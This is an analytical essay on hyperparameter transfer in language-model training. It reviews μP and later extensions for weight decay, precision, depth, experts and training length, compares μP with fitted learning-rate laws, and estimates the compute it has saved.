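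Chickering and colleagues searched over learning rate and decay together in models with 26 to 177 million parameters, and also varied depth, batch size and the number of steps. When they scaled decay by their rule, the variance of the best learning rate across sizes was about a ninth of its value under ordinary μP. The decay coefficient also transferred, but 1/(ηλT) transferred slightly better. This quantity, where T is the number of steps, measures how long decay takes as a fraction of the run. The models are too small to show whether these results hold in large ones.

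The best weight decay may also change within a run. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) multiplies the decay by the ratio of the current learning rate to the peak rate, so the decay falls as the learning rate falls. With this change, a model with about 930 million parameters reached the same loss in 30% fewer steps. Both versions used a λ of 0.1, so some of the gain may come from applying less decay overall.

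### Low-precision arithmetic

The settings copied in the GPT-3 test failed in 16-bit arithmetic, and newer chips offer 8-bit formats (FP8) that are faster but represent a much narrower range of values. *u-μP*, which comes mainly from the chip maker Graphcore and the AI company Aleph Alpha, points out that μP keeps the size of activations independent of width but doesn't specify what that size should be. The method therefore also requires weights, activations and gradients to start with a variance of one, which puts them near the middle of the range a number format can represent.

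u-μP changes how a hidden layer's weights are scaled, but not how the layer trains. Under Adam, a developer can multiply a layer's multiplier by θ and divide its initial weights and learning rate by θ without affecting training. A hidden layer under μP has a multiplier of 1, initial weights of size 1/√n and a learning rate proportional to 1/n. With θ = 1/√n, the multiplier becomes 1/√n, the initial weights have size 1 and the learning rate is proportional to 1/√n. At width 4,096, the stored weights are then around 1 instead of around 0.016. The embedding layer is an exception, because u-μP lowers its learning rate in wide models and μP does not.

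Models using u-μP lost very little performance when trained with FP8 inputs to most of their matrix multiplications. The best learning rate at width 256 was close to the best at width 4,096.

Tuning also took fewer trials. Under Adam, a layer's training depends on the ratio of the learning rate to the scale of the initial weights, so the best value of each setting depends on the other and a developer has to search for both together. *u-μP* suggests that this is why earlier searches took hundreds of runs. With the initial scale fixed at 1, the researchers could tune the remaining settings one at a time, and tuning the learning rate alone was enough to get close to the best loss.

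### Depth

The original derivation of μP holds the number of layers fixed. A Transformer adds the output of each block of layers to a running signal, so a deeper network adds up more contributions. The main proposals for depth shrink each contribution by a power of the depth L:

new signal = old signal + L^(−α) × block output.

At the start of training, the contributions are unrelated and their sum grows like √L, so α = ½ is enough to keep the signal stable. Yang and three co-authors recommended this value in the sixth Tensor Programs paper (2023), but argued that no choice of α gives true transfer across depth. Their rule was for blocks with a single linear layer, and Transformer blocks have at least two.

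Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, a collaboration between Cerebras and several universities, found that α = 1 does give transfer. They call the resulting rule CompleteP. Their explanation starts from a block that multiplies its input by two weights in turn. For all the blocks together to change the signal at a rate that doesn't depend on depth, training has to move each weight by an amount proportional to L^(α−1). The effect on the signal then has two parts:

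- a part from changing either weight alone, of order L^(−α) × L^(α−1) = 1/L;
- a part from changing both together, of order L^(−α) × L^(2α−2) = L^(α−2).

The joint effect is smaller than the separate effects by a factor of L^(α−1). With α = ½, going from 2 layers to 128 makes the joint effect eight times weaker relative to the separate effects, so the deep network learns more linearly than the shallow one and its best settings may differ. With α = 1, the ratio is the same at every depth. This argument is heuristic, but Chickering and colleagues later reached the same exponent by requiring instead that the sum of L contributions stay bounded as L grows, which makes each contribution proportional to 1/L.

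Dey and colleagues first trained models with 2 to 128 layers on 300 million tokens each. As depth changed, the best learning rate and initialization scale stayed the same under CompleteP but shifted under SP, μP and the rule with α = ½. In more realistic runs, with 20 tokens per parameter and tuned weight decay, the loss was much less sensitive to the learning rate, but CompleteP still did best. The table gives its results for models with about 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings.

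| | 32 layers, width 1,984 | 179 layers, width 832 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, μP | 2.302 | 2.386 |
| Loss, α = ½ | 2.326 | 2.417 |
| Loss, CompleteP | 2.286 | 2.330 |
| Compute saved by CompleteP compared with μP | 11.8% | 34.4% |

The rule with α = ½ did worse than plain μP, which has no correction for depth. The 11.8% saving is the more relevant of the two because it applies to a model of sensible shape, and few developers would build a model of this size with 179 layers. Dey and colleagues calculated both savings from a curve fitted to models of only three sizes, but the differences in loss don't depend on the curve.

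The μP baseline was also at a disadvantage, because its settings had been tuned on a model with 2 layers. In the GPT-3 test, the proxy had all 32 layers of the target. A developer who uses a full-depth proxy avoids the mismatch in depth and would probably gain less from CompleteP, but the proxy takes about 16 times as much compute as one with 2 layers.

CompleteP also weakens the old rule of thumb that a model's width should be about 100 times its depth. Many developers adopted this ratio on the recommendation of Kaplan and colleagues, whose comparison used SP, under which deep models are poorly tuned. With CompleteP, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stayed within 1% of the best loss when its width was only 12 times its depth, compared with at least 39 times under μP.

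### Mixture-of-experts and grouped-query attention

μP assigns each weight matrix a learning rate according to which of its dimensions grow with the width. That is less obvious in a mixture-of-experts model, because developers usually enlarge such a model by adding experts while the internal size of each expert stays fixed. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Scale Step by Step*, worked out a version for the Korean company Kakao. The first matrix in an expert takes its input from the main signal, so its learning rate falls in proportion to 1/n. The second takes its input from the expert's fixed interior and keeps a constant rate.

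Kim and colleagues tested the rule with Muon, a newer optimizer that gives each matrix update equal strength in every direction. Their smallest model had a width of 256, 16 experts and 0.6 billion total parameters. They increased both width and the number of experts by up to a factor of eight, reaching 30.7 billion parameters. The same learning rate was best at all four sizes under μP, while the best rate shifted under SP. The training runs were short, at only 1.3 billion tokens each. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that, because width and the number of experts grew together, the test doesn't show whether the rule would hold if a developer added experts without widening the model.

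Chickering and colleagues trace the failure of the original rule for grouped-query attention to the coordinate check, which measures how much a layer's activations change. Activations change both because the layer's own weights have changed and because its input from earlier layers has changed. The second effect can be the right size even when the first is far too small, and the activations then look normal. Measuring the weight updates directly revealed the error.

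Their corrected rule brings the best learning rates closer together, but the results get noisier as more queries share a key. They suggest avoiding grouped-query attention where reliable transfer is critical, but a developer who keeps the number of queries per key fixed has little need to avoid it.

Lingle's earlier report of successful transfer with multi-query attention, the extreme case in which all queries share one key, seems contradictory. The number of queries per key in those models rose from 1 to 16 as the width grew. Under the corrected rule, the widest model's learning rate for keys and values should have been 2.5 times higher. An error of that size in one part of the network could easily go undetected when the learning rates tested are a factor of four apart.

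### Longer training and larger batches

The best learning rate also depends on how long training lasts, which the theory behind μP doesn't cover. Kim and colleagues trained a model with 5.6 billion parameters and another twice as wide on up to 100 billion tokens. The best rate fell slightly as the number of tokens grew, but it was nearly the same for both models at any given number of tokens. A developer can therefore use μP to adjust the learning rate for width and fit a separate trend to adjust it for training length.

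They did this for a model with 155 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active for each token, which they planned to train on 10 trillion tokens:

1. They trained a proxy a quarter as wide at several constant learning rates, in five runs of about 500 billion tokens each.
2. Every 10 billion tokens they measured the loss of a running average of the weights. Averaging imitates the improvement that normally comes when the learning rate falls at the end of a run, so a single run can stand in for many shorter ones.
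3. At each of these points they fitted a parabola to the loss against the logarithm of the learning rate, and took its lowest point as the best rate.
4. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the best rate against the logarithm of the number of tokens, and extended it to 10 trillion. It gave a rate of 0.000385.

The line fits well, with an R² of 0.95, but this is limited evidence because all the points come from the same five runs and lie between 255 and 502 billion tokens. Kim and colleagues measured a trend over one doubling and extended it by another factor of 20. If the true exponent differs from theirs by 0.1, the predicted rate is off by about 35%. This error may not matter much, since being off by a factor of two made Lingle's largest model only 0.3% worse.

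The final run had no loss spikes, which the team counts as support for the predicted learning rate, but a rate that was too low would also have given a smooth loss curve. The team couldn't afford a sweep of learning rates at full size, so nobody knows how close the predicted rate was to the best one.

Tuning took little compute relative to the final run, but perhaps not as little as Kim and colleagues report. They put the final run at about 98 times the compute of all the proxy runs together, which would make tuning about 1% of the final run's compute. The 6 × N × D rule, counting active parameters, gives about 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the final run and about 5 × 10²² FLOP for the five proxy runs together, or 5%. The factor of 98 fits a single proxy run much better than all five.

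Batch size is less settled. Lingle tried batches four times larger and four times smaller with the same number of tokens, and scaled the learning rate with the square root of batch size, doubling or halving it. The best base learning rate was still 1/64 at every width, so the square-root rule can't be far wrong, but the grid of learning rates was too coarse to confirm it. Kim and colleagues point out that published results conflict on whether the best batch size depends on compute or only on the number of tokens. They chose a batch of 32 million tokens to suit their hardware and tuned the learning rate for that size. Chickering and colleagues mention later work by Mlodozeniec and colleagues that extends CompleteP's rules to batch size.

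### Why the best learning rate settles before the loss does

*Tensor Programs V* couldn't explain why the best hyperparameters stabilize at a smaller width than the loss does. The theory implies that both converge as the network widens, but not that one converges faster than the other.

Part of the answer is geometry. Near its lowest point, a smooth curve of loss against learning rate looks like a parabola, so halving the error in the learning rate cuts the resulting loss to a quarter. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, build on this by comparing a network of width n with an infinitely wide one:

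- aₙ is the difference between their best achievable losses;
- bₙ is the difference between their best hyperparameters;
- cₙ is the extra loss of the infinitely wide network when it uses the settings tuned at width n.

Under fairly mild conditions, cₙ is proportional to bₙ² and shrinks at least as fast as aₙ. Copying settings is then never worse than tuning the final model directly, given enough compute. It is better only if cₙ shrinks faster than aₙ. If aₙ falls like n^(−p) and bₙ like n^(−q), this requires q > p/2.

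For example, suppose there is one hyperparameter, training compute is proportional to n², and p = 1. With direct tuning, the gap to the best possible loss scales as the compute budget to the power −0.4. With copying and q = 1, the exponent is −0.5, so a thousandfold larger budget reduces the gap by a factor of 32 instead of 16. With q = ½, copying from the proxy does only as well as direct tuning.

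μP alone doesn't guarantee that q is large enough. Ghosh and colleagues trained small two-layer networks under μP on an artificial task, in which the answer depends on only a few directions in random input data. The best learning rate jumped abruptly at a width of 8,192, and the value that had suited narrower networks was clearly worse for wider ones. If transfer works well in language models, the reason must lie partly in the data and in how such models learn from it.

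They suggest that only part of training depends much on width. To test this, they split the updates of each weight matrix into the few directions that lower the loss most and the rest. In Llama-type models, the leading directions lowered the loss by about the same amount at every width and accounted for most of the total reduction. The remaining directions contributed more in wider models, especially late in training. A learning rate that suits the leading directions is then close to the best for the whole model, and a narrow proxy is enough to find it. The leading directions mostly improved predictions on easy examples, and the others mostly improved predictions on hard ones.

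This account is plausible, but Ghosh and colleagues offer it as a conjecture, and it fits some optimizers better than others. With Muon, the improvement was spread over many more directions, so a narrow proxy should be less reliable. Yet Kakao's learning rates transferred well with Muon over an eightfold increase in width. Either those runs were too short to reveal a drift, or the leading directions are only part of the explanation.

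Other work gives partial answers. In 2024 Noci and colleagues found that under μP the sharpest curvature of the loss converges quickly as width grows. Curvature limits how large a learning rate can be before training diverges, but as Ghosh and colleagues note, its connection to the best learning rate is unclear. In 2025 Hayou proved that in linear networks under μP the best learning rate converges to a nonzero constant. The proof confirms for a simple case what *Tensor Programs V* had argued informally, but it doesn't show that convergence is fast enough for a small proxy to be worth using.

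### What a developer can copy in 2026

The safest proxy is still one that differs from the target only in width. Any other difference requires an additional rule, and some of these rules have much stronger evidence than others.

| Difference between proxy and target | What to do | Largest direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Width | copy the learning rate under μP, and leave out trainable gains | 10 billion parameters |
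| Weight decay in a wider model | use independent decay, or raise λ with the width | about 1 billion parameters |
| Depth | keep it the same, or use CompleteP | 128 layers in short runs, 1.5 billion parameters in longer ones |
| More experts, added along with width | copy the learning rate under the adapted rule | 31 billion parameters in total, in short runs |
| Queries per key | keep the number the same, since the corrected rule is noisy | small models |
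| Batch size | keep it the same, or apply a square-root rule and check the result | 1.2 billion parameters, batches four times larger or smaller |
| Training length | fit a trend to proxy runs | 100 billion tokens; extrapolation to 10 trillion unchecked |

Of these, training length takes the most compute to get right. A narrow proxy reduces the compute per step but not the number of tokens needed to see how the best learning rate changes over time. This is why Kakao's five proxy runs used 2.5 trillion tokens in total.

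## Could engineers have got the same result without the theory?

Engineers could probably have found good learning rates for large models without the theory, because several companies have since done so by fitting trends to small models. Two other apparent alternatives use μP's learning rates but drop other parts of it. The theory's effect on the pace of AI therefore depends on how much sooner it gave developers a workable method.

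### Fitting a trend to small models

A developer can measure the best learning rate at a few small sizes and extend the trend. If sweeps give a best rate of 0.004 for a model with 10 million parameters and 0.002 for one with 100 million, the rate halves with every tenfold increase in size. This trend is a power law, a straight line on logarithmic axes, and extending it to 10 billion parameters gives 0.0005. Extending the trend also magnifies small errors. If the second sweep had found 0.0024 instead, the prediction would be about 0.00086, or 70% higher.

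In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a law of this type that depends only on training compute C:

learning rate = 0.3118 × C^(−0.125).

Doubling the compute lowers the rate by 8%. DeepSeek checked its predictions on models with 7 and 67 billion parameters, according to Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues (2026), in *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?*

The most expensive public attempt comes from StepFun, another Chinese developer. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 models, using almost a million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. They varied learning rate and batch size together, at seven model sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters and with 2 to 100 billion training tokens. Their result, which they call Step Law, is

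learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^0.307,

with a batch size of 0.58 × D^0.571 tokens. They kept the largest model with the longest training out of the fit as a test. For that case the law gives a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch of 1.1 million tokens. The resulting loss was within 0.1% of the best that they found by training 120 models with different settings.

DeepSeek's law gives half that learning rate for the same model, and Li and colleagues put the resulting loss 0.93% above the best. The figure for Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 formula was 0.95%. The comparison favours StepFun because the best peak rate depends on how far the rate falls by the end of training. StepFun's runs all ended at the same very low rate. Li and colleagues note that earlier laws typically assumed the more common schedule, which ends at a tenth of the peak, and they found that its best peak is lower.

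Laws fitted by different teams also conflict. If a model grows tenfold and the data stay the same, Step Law cuts the learning rate to a fifth of its previous value, while the law in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* cuts it only to three-fifths. With more data, Step Law raises the rate and the other law lowers it. Batch size may account for much of this difference in how the laws respond to data. StepFun's batches grow with the data, and under a square-root rule that growth alone would raise the learning rate in proportion to D^0.29, which is almost all of the increase in Step Law. The other team kept its batches at 4 million tokens.

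A law can also fail outside the range where it was measured. Romanyukov and colleagues trained models with 0.25 to 2 million parameters on simple stories. A power law again described the best learning rates, but Step Law's predictions were typically four times too high. These models also had a much smaller vocabulary and different data, so size may not be the only cause. A developer with a new setup would be wise to fit the law again, just as a user of μP has to tune a new proxy.

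In *Weight Scale Rebalancing*, Hou, Graham and Yurtsever (2026) tried to remove even that step. After each training update, their method rescales pairs of weight matrices to a fixed length and stores the removed scale separately, so that a simple rule can set each layer's learning rate from its shape. They chose the rule's one constant by testing five candidates on small image classifiers. Without further tuning, the results for language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters were competitive with those of ordinary training tuned separately at each size.

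### A direct comparison with μTransfer

*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, from Shanghai AI Laboratory and two Chinese universities, compares fitting and μTransfer on mixture-of-experts models. For the fit, the team trained models with 0.55, 1, 2 and 3 billion parameters on about 120 billion tokens each and extrapolated their losses to 500 billion tokens. For μTransfer, they tuned the learning rate and initialization scale on a proxy model with 2 billion parameters. They then used each method's settings to train models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens.

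The fitted learning rate did better at both sizes. The team trained the 4-billion-parameter models for another 100 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate. On the MMLU exam questions, the model with the fitted rate then scored 43.5% and the μTransfer model 42.2%. On a Chinese counterpart, the scores were 42.8% and 40.6%. Guessing would give 25% on either test.

Extra compute doesn't seem to explain the result. The team searched over seven learning rates. If it tried all seven at all four model sizes, and the small models used about the same share of their weights per token as the large ones, the fit took about 90% of the compute used for the 12-billion-parameter run. Running the proxy seven times to tune the learning rate and seven times to tune the initialization scale would have taken about as much compute as the fit.

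The result is stronger evidence against a recent extension of μP than against the original. For the smaller target, the team changed only the width of the proxy, so a faulty rule for depth can't explain the result there. But the μTransfer settings also relied on new rules for experts and training length, and the team acknowledges that its findings may not hold for dense models.

The experiments also show that a change in architecture can replace part of what μP does. These models use QK-Norm, which normalizes the query and key vectors in the attention layers before the network computes attention scores from them. Under SP, QK-Norm kept these scores from growing out of control as the models got wider. When the team removed it, the scores did grow out of control, as *Tensor Programs V* had described.

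### Different parametrizations, the same learning rates

*Tensor Programs V* argued that μP should be the only parametrization under which settings transfer across width. Everett, Xiao and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with tens of thousands of Transformers in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024). They combined four parametrizations with three optimizers at 14 widths, from 128 to 16,384, and their largest model had 26.8 billion parameters.

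The claim of uniqueness depends on an assumption about alignment, the degree to which the terms in a sum reinforce each other. With full alignment, a sum of n terms grows like n instead of √n. Yang and Hu assumed that the initial output weights become fully aligned with training's changes to the layer below. SP's output weights would then be too large for a wide network to learn features without its outputs blowing up. Everett and colleagues measured each layer's overall alignment on a scale where 0.5 means none and 1 means full. In the output layer, it briefly exceeded 0.9 under μP but peaked between 0.7 and 0.8 under SP. If alignment is weaker than Yang and Hu assumed, SP can learn features too, as long as each type of layer has its own learning rate.

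Everett and colleagues derived such rates for all four parametrizations. They also tuned a constant multiplier for each type of layer on a model of width 1,024 and reused those multipliers at every other width. The table shows the loss of the largest models, trained with Adam.

| Parametrization | One learning rate | Separate rates | Separate rates, tuned multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 2.625 | 2.576 | 2.572 |
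| NTK | 2.592 | 2.615 | 2.591 |
| μP | 2.727 | 2.646 | 2.599 |
| Mean-field | 2.638 | 2.630 | 2.633 |

With separate rates and tuned multipliers, the best base learning rate hardly depended on width under three of the four rules. Over the full 128-fold range of widths, the fitted trend fell by about a fifth under SP and a quarter under μP. Under the mean-field rule it rose 3.5-fold, which Everett and colleagues attribute partly to a numerical problem in Adam. SP gave the lowest loss, and an SP model with 15.3 billion parameters beat the μP model with 26.8 billion.

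These runs were short. Each model trained without weight decay on about 6.6 billion tokens, which was a quarter of a token per parameter for the largest model. Further experiments suggested that learning rates should fall faster as width grows when training is longer.

The winning version of SP has a constant learning rate for the embeddings and a rate proportional to 1/n for the hidden and output layers. *Tensor Programs V* had given the same rates for μP with Adam two years earlier, but the winning version keeps SP's larger initial output weights. The experiment therefore undermines the claim that μP is unique, but supports the theory's account of how fast each layer should learn.

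Adafactor, an optimizer published by Shazeer and Stern in 2018, is a better example of a route without the theory. It multiplies each layer's update by the typical size of the layer's weights. Hidden weights start smaller in wider networks, so their updates shrink automatically. Everett and colleagues added this feature to Adam and went back to a single learning rate for all layers. SP then reached a loss of 2.580, almost as good as its best result with separate rates. Everett and colleagues observe that the feature does "with the optimizer alone" what the theory of width scaling is meant to do through learning rates. Engineers had much of the remedy two years before μP, although the best learning rate still drifted somewhat with width in some variants.

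### One change out of four

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, asked which part of μP makes transfer work. They first needed a way to measure transfer, since a best learning rate that stays in place is of little use if the loss is poor or erratic. They describe the loss at width n by

loss = L∞ + A n^(−α) + ½ C n^γ × (ν − ν∞ − B n^(−β))²,

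where ν is the logarithm of the learning rate. The first two terms give the best achievable loss, and the last is the penalty for missing the best rate. From this they obtain three measures:

- the predictability error, which is the average squared difference between the formula and the measured losses;
- the robustness exponent κ = α − 2β + γ;
- the loss gap, which is how far the parametrization would fall short of the best one at infinite width.

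As width n grows, the error in a copied learning rate shrinks like n^(−β), so the penalty changes like n^(γ − 2β). The improvement still available from greater width shrinks like n^(−α). The ratio of the penalty to that improvement is therefore proportional to n^κ, where κ = α + γ − 2β, and a negative κ means that copying errors matter less as models get wider. With α = β = 0.5 and γ = 0, for example, κ is −0.5, and a model four times as wide has half the relative penalty. When γ is zero, a negative κ is the condition for useful transfer that Ghosh and colleagues derived.

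Kalra and Barkeshli trained Transformers with widths from 128 to 2,048 and up to about a billion parameters, mostly on 10 billion tokens. SP and μP differed in the learning rates of the embeddings and normalization layers, the initial size of the output weights, and the scaling of attention. The researchers tested all 16 combinations of these four differences. SP and μP had similar loss gaps and both had a clearly negative κ, but SP's predictability error was about three times as large as μP's, because training became unstable near the best learning rate.

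Raising the embeddings' learning rate by a factor of the width was enough to make SP match μP on all three measures. Lowering it under μP brought back the instability. The timing also mattered, as lowering the rate early in a μP run raised the final loss by 0.1 to 0.2, more than the 0.05 difference between the two models in the GPT-3 test. The researchers conclude that the full set of μP rules is excessive for models trained with AdamW.

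This single fix depends on more theory than it seems to, because Kalra and Barkeshli's version of SP already divides every learning rate by the width. After the fix, the embeddings have a constant learning rate, the hidden and output layers have a rate proportional to 1/n, and the initialization is still SP's. The same recipe performed best in Everett and colleagues' experiments. Two teams reached it by different methods, which is good evidence that the change to the initial output weights is unnecessary.

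Their evidence on robustness is weaker. Changing the attention scaling in either direction made κ strongly positive in some combinations. But the attention vectors had 64 entries at every width, so the two scalings differed only by a constant factor of 8, and the theory gives no reason why that should spoil transfer across width. The estimate may be fragile because β is hard to determine when the best learning rate barely moves. The researchers resolve such cases by assuming fast convergence and capping the exponents at 2. They also trained each configuration only once.

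The Shanghai team reached a different conclusion about embeddings. It searched for separate learning rates for the embeddings, the hidden layers, the output layer and the router that assigns tokens to experts, and found no useful gain over a single rate. In a test on the 4-billion-parameter model, the loss curves for the two approaches ended within 0.01 of each other. The team may have searched too narrow a range. Kalra and Barkeshli's fix multiplies the embedding rate by as much as 2,048, while the highest rate in the Shanghai team's main search was 25 times the lowest. QK-Norm could also have removed some of the instability that makes slow embeddings harmful.

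### What the theory contributed

Engineers learned from the theory to watch a model's width. Most fitted laws use the total number of parameters, but StepFun's data suggest that width matters separately. Li and colleagues compared eight models with 429 million parameters each, trained on the same amount of data. The two models with a width of 1,280 did best at learning rates of 0.0014 and 0.0020, and the three with a width of 2,048 all did best at 0.00098. μP predicts that the best learning rate for the hidden layers should differ by a factor of 1.6 between these widths. The pattern fits the theory, although the grid was too coarse to confirm the exact factor, and Li and colleagues interpret the results as showing that shape makes little difference.

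The theory also predicted failures that small experiments can miss, such as the fall in SP's largest usable learning rate, which Yang and Hu predicted in 2020. *Tensor Programs V* then identified the learning rates of the input and output layers as part of SP's problem, four years before Kalra and Barkeshli singled out the embeddings. Everett and colleagues used the same kind of reasoning to find a fault in Adam. Adam adds a tiny constant to the number it divides by, and gradients shrink as networks widen, so the constant eventually outweighs them. They correctly predicted that the mean-field rule would suffer most. A trend fitted to narrow models would not reveal such a fault before it appeared.

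Most of the alternatives came after μP, and several build on it.

| Year | Method | Source of the scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mean-field limit, one hidden layer | theory |
| 2018 | Adafactor | size of the existing weights |
| 2020 | Kaplan and colleagues' formula | fit to small models |
| 2020 | μP | theory |
| 2021 | μTransfer | theory, checked by experiment |
| 2024 | DeepSeek's law | fit to small models |
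| 2024 | SP with separate learning rates | theory, with constants from experiment |
| 2025 | Step Law | fit to small models |
| 2026 | SP with faster embeddings | μP with some parts removed |
| 2026 | Weight rebalancing | rule fitted to image models |

Until Hayou's *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025), which covers only linear networks, developers relied on experiments and an informal argument rather than a proof. Everett and colleagues' tests contradicted the argument's strongest claim, that no other parametrization would work.

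### Would a toy model have been enough?

Another objection is that width scaling was useful but didn't need Tensor Programs, because μP can be derived from a two-layer linear network. This is largely correct as mathematics. The two-layer network has no weights between hidden layers, and such weights make up most of a large Transformer, but the 2023 spectral argument covers them. That argument needed a result from Tensor Programs only for its extension to Adam.

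The history gives less support to the objection. In a network with one hidden layer, μP is equivalent to the mean-field limit, which several groups had published by 2018. Yang and Hu did not publish the rule for deep networks with ordinary random initialization until two years later, and they found it by using Tensor Programs to analyse the whole training process. Researchers who already knew the answer later produced the short derivations for deep networks.

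Although the theory came first, someone in 2018 could have worked out most of the μP rule in an afternoon by asking how much each layer's output changes after one training step. Theorists instead found μP by asking which infinite-width limits exist. The answer happened to include a tuning method, which could have been derived with much less mathematics.

The public record suggests that the theory gave developers a lead of about two years. Microsoft and OpenAI presented μTransfer in late 2021, and DeepSeek published a fitted law tested on a 67-billion-parameter model in 2024. The lead may have been shorter, since OpenAI was already fitting learning rates in 2020 and closed laboratories rarely publish their methods. It may also have been longer, because later teams already had evidence from μP that the best settings follow a regular pattern. Only developers who used μP in the meantime benefited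 from the lead. Most of the well-documented μP models from those years had 13 billion parameters or fewer, although OpenAI and xAI may have used the method on much larger ones.

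## How much compute has it saved?

No developer seems to have published both how much compute it used for tuning with μP and how much it would have used without it. Kakao comes closest, with an estimate of the sweeps it skipped by using μP. The saving depends on what a developer would otherwise have done. In the GPT-3 test, estimates range from a saving of almost eleven training runs to a slight increase in compute. The most realistic alternative today is fitting a trend to small models, and compared with that, μP probably saves between zero and a fifth of the final run's compute.

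### The same search at full size

Running the GPT-3 test's 467 trials on the 6.7-billion-parameter target would have taken 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 10.9 times the compute of the final run. Running them on the proxy took 0.065 times the compute of the final run, so by this comparison μP saved compute equal to 10.8 final runs.

Nobody would have paid for that search. *Tensor Programs V* calls tuning at this scale infeasible without μTransfer, and laboratory budgets support this. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research organization Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, including 9.6% on final training runs of released models. If OpenAI had spent 10.9 times as much on tuning those models as on training them, tuning alone would have cost 105% of that budget.

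The size of this saving is also a poor measure of the method, because it grows with the size of the target model. The proxy was 168 times smaller than the 6.7-billion-parameter model, and it would have been about 4,400 times smaller than the largest GPT-3 model. One search can serve a whole family of models, so the compute it used would have fallen to 0.25% of the largest model's training run. But a developer that was never going to tune a 175-billion-parameter model 467 times saves nothing by avoiding those runs. It is more plausible that the developer would have made one extra attempt at full size. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model, skipping that attempt would have saved about 0.94 training runs after subtracting the compute used by the proxy search.

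### Copying the published settings

OpenAI already had settings for a model of this size, and reusing them takes no compute. Finding them did take compute, and Cerebras attributes the learning rates of well-known models under standard parametrization to "very expensive manual tuning". Compared with reusing OpenAI's settings, μP increased compute use by 6.5%, so any benefit must come from the better model it produced.

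A scaling law, which relates loss to training compute, can put a price on that benefit. Dey and colleagues fitted one to the Cerebras-GPT models:

L = (C / (5.984 × 10²²))^(−0.0737) + 0.5066.

The constant at the end, 0.5066, is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The re-run of GPT-3 ended at a loss of 2.03 and the μTransfer model at 1.98. Subtracting the constant from each leaves 1.523 and 1.473, which differ by a factor of 1.034. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would need about 1.57 times as much of it (1.034^(1/0.0737)).

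Dey and colleagues fitted their law to a different dataset, where it gives a loss of 1.63 for a run of this size, compared with 2.03 for the re-run. The original GPT-3 paper has a law for OpenAI's models, L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048), with C in units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. It gives 2.03 for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, matching the re-run. Under this law, lowering the loss from 2.03 to 1.98 is equivalent to using (2.03/1.98)^(1/0.048), or 1.68, times the compute. Because the losses are rounded to two decimals, the true gap between them could be from 0.04 to 0.06, so the two laws give a factor between 1.4 and 1.9.

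A scaling law fitted to another dataset can give a badly wrong estimate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) subtract a floor of 1.9 from the losses in their own experiments and report a scaling exponent of 0.093. With those numbers, the same gap of 0.05 would correspond to a compute factor of about 185, which is absurd. The factor is so large because the GPT-3 losses are very close to a floor that belongs to other data.

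Comparing the smaller μTransfer model with the published 13-billion-parameter model gives a similar answer without a scaling law. The larger model took 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train, 1.94 times as much as the smaller one. If the two are equally good, using 0.08 × 10²² FLOP for tuning saved 1.1 × 10²² FLOP in training. The GPT-3 scaling law suggests that the larger model is slightly better. It predicts a loss of 1.96 for that model, and by this estimate the μTransfer model closed roughly three-quarters of the compute gap between the two, measured on a logarithmic scale.

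A smaller model of equal quality also takes less compute to use. At 2 FLOP per parameter, the 6.7-billion-parameter model saves 12.6 billion FLOP on every input or output token compared with the larger one. After about a trillion tokens, the saving equals the compute used to train the smaller model. Dey and colleagues recommend counting the compute for expected use as well as training when comparing models. For a popular model, use could easily account for most of the saving.

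It is unclear how much of this gap is due to μP, because the μTransfer model and the re-run also differed in position encoding, learning-rate schedule and numerical precision. In experiments on small Transformers, Gundlach and colleagues found only small gains from better position encodings and negligible differences between common schedules. This makes it less likely that either explains the whole gap, but their models were hundreds of times smaller.

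A FLOP count weights 32-bit and 16-bit operations equally, but the chips used for the test are several times slower at 32-bit operations. The μTransfer model, trained in 32-bit arithmetic, may therefore have taken more chip time to train than a 13-billion-parameter model in 16-bit arithmetic.

The Cerebras-GPT experiment is a cleaner comparison and shows a much smaller saving. The reported average reduction in loss of 0.43% is equivalent to about 8% of compute under the experiment's own scaling law. Converting the five pairs of models separately gives an average gain of between 5% and 6%, with results ranging from 24% at 590 million parameters to −11% at 2.7 billion. The hyperparameter search used 3% as much compute as the largest run, so the net saving is a few percent.

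Even that saving is hard to distinguish from zero, because the variation in loss between random seeds corresponds to 6% or 7% of compute. A developer who trains one model with μP and one without can't tell whether μP saved a tenth of the run's compute.

### Fitting a trend to small models

Fitting a trend also avoids tuning at full size, so μP can save only the difference between two fairly small sweeps. Kim and colleagues estimated that difference for Kakao's 155-billion-parameter model. Their five proxy runs took 64.8 ZFLOP (one ZFLOP is 10²¹ FLOP). Without μP, they would also have swept the learning rate on models 1.5 and 2 times as wide, using another 240.3 ZFLOP. Tuning took about 5% as much compute as the final run, and the skipped sweeps would have added another 19% of the final run's compute.

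Kakao never ran those larger sweeps, and it could have chosen sweeps that needed less compute. Developers that fit learning-rate laws often use much smaller models. The largest model StepFun used for this had a billion parameters, while even Kakao's proxy model had 3.3 billion active parameters per token.

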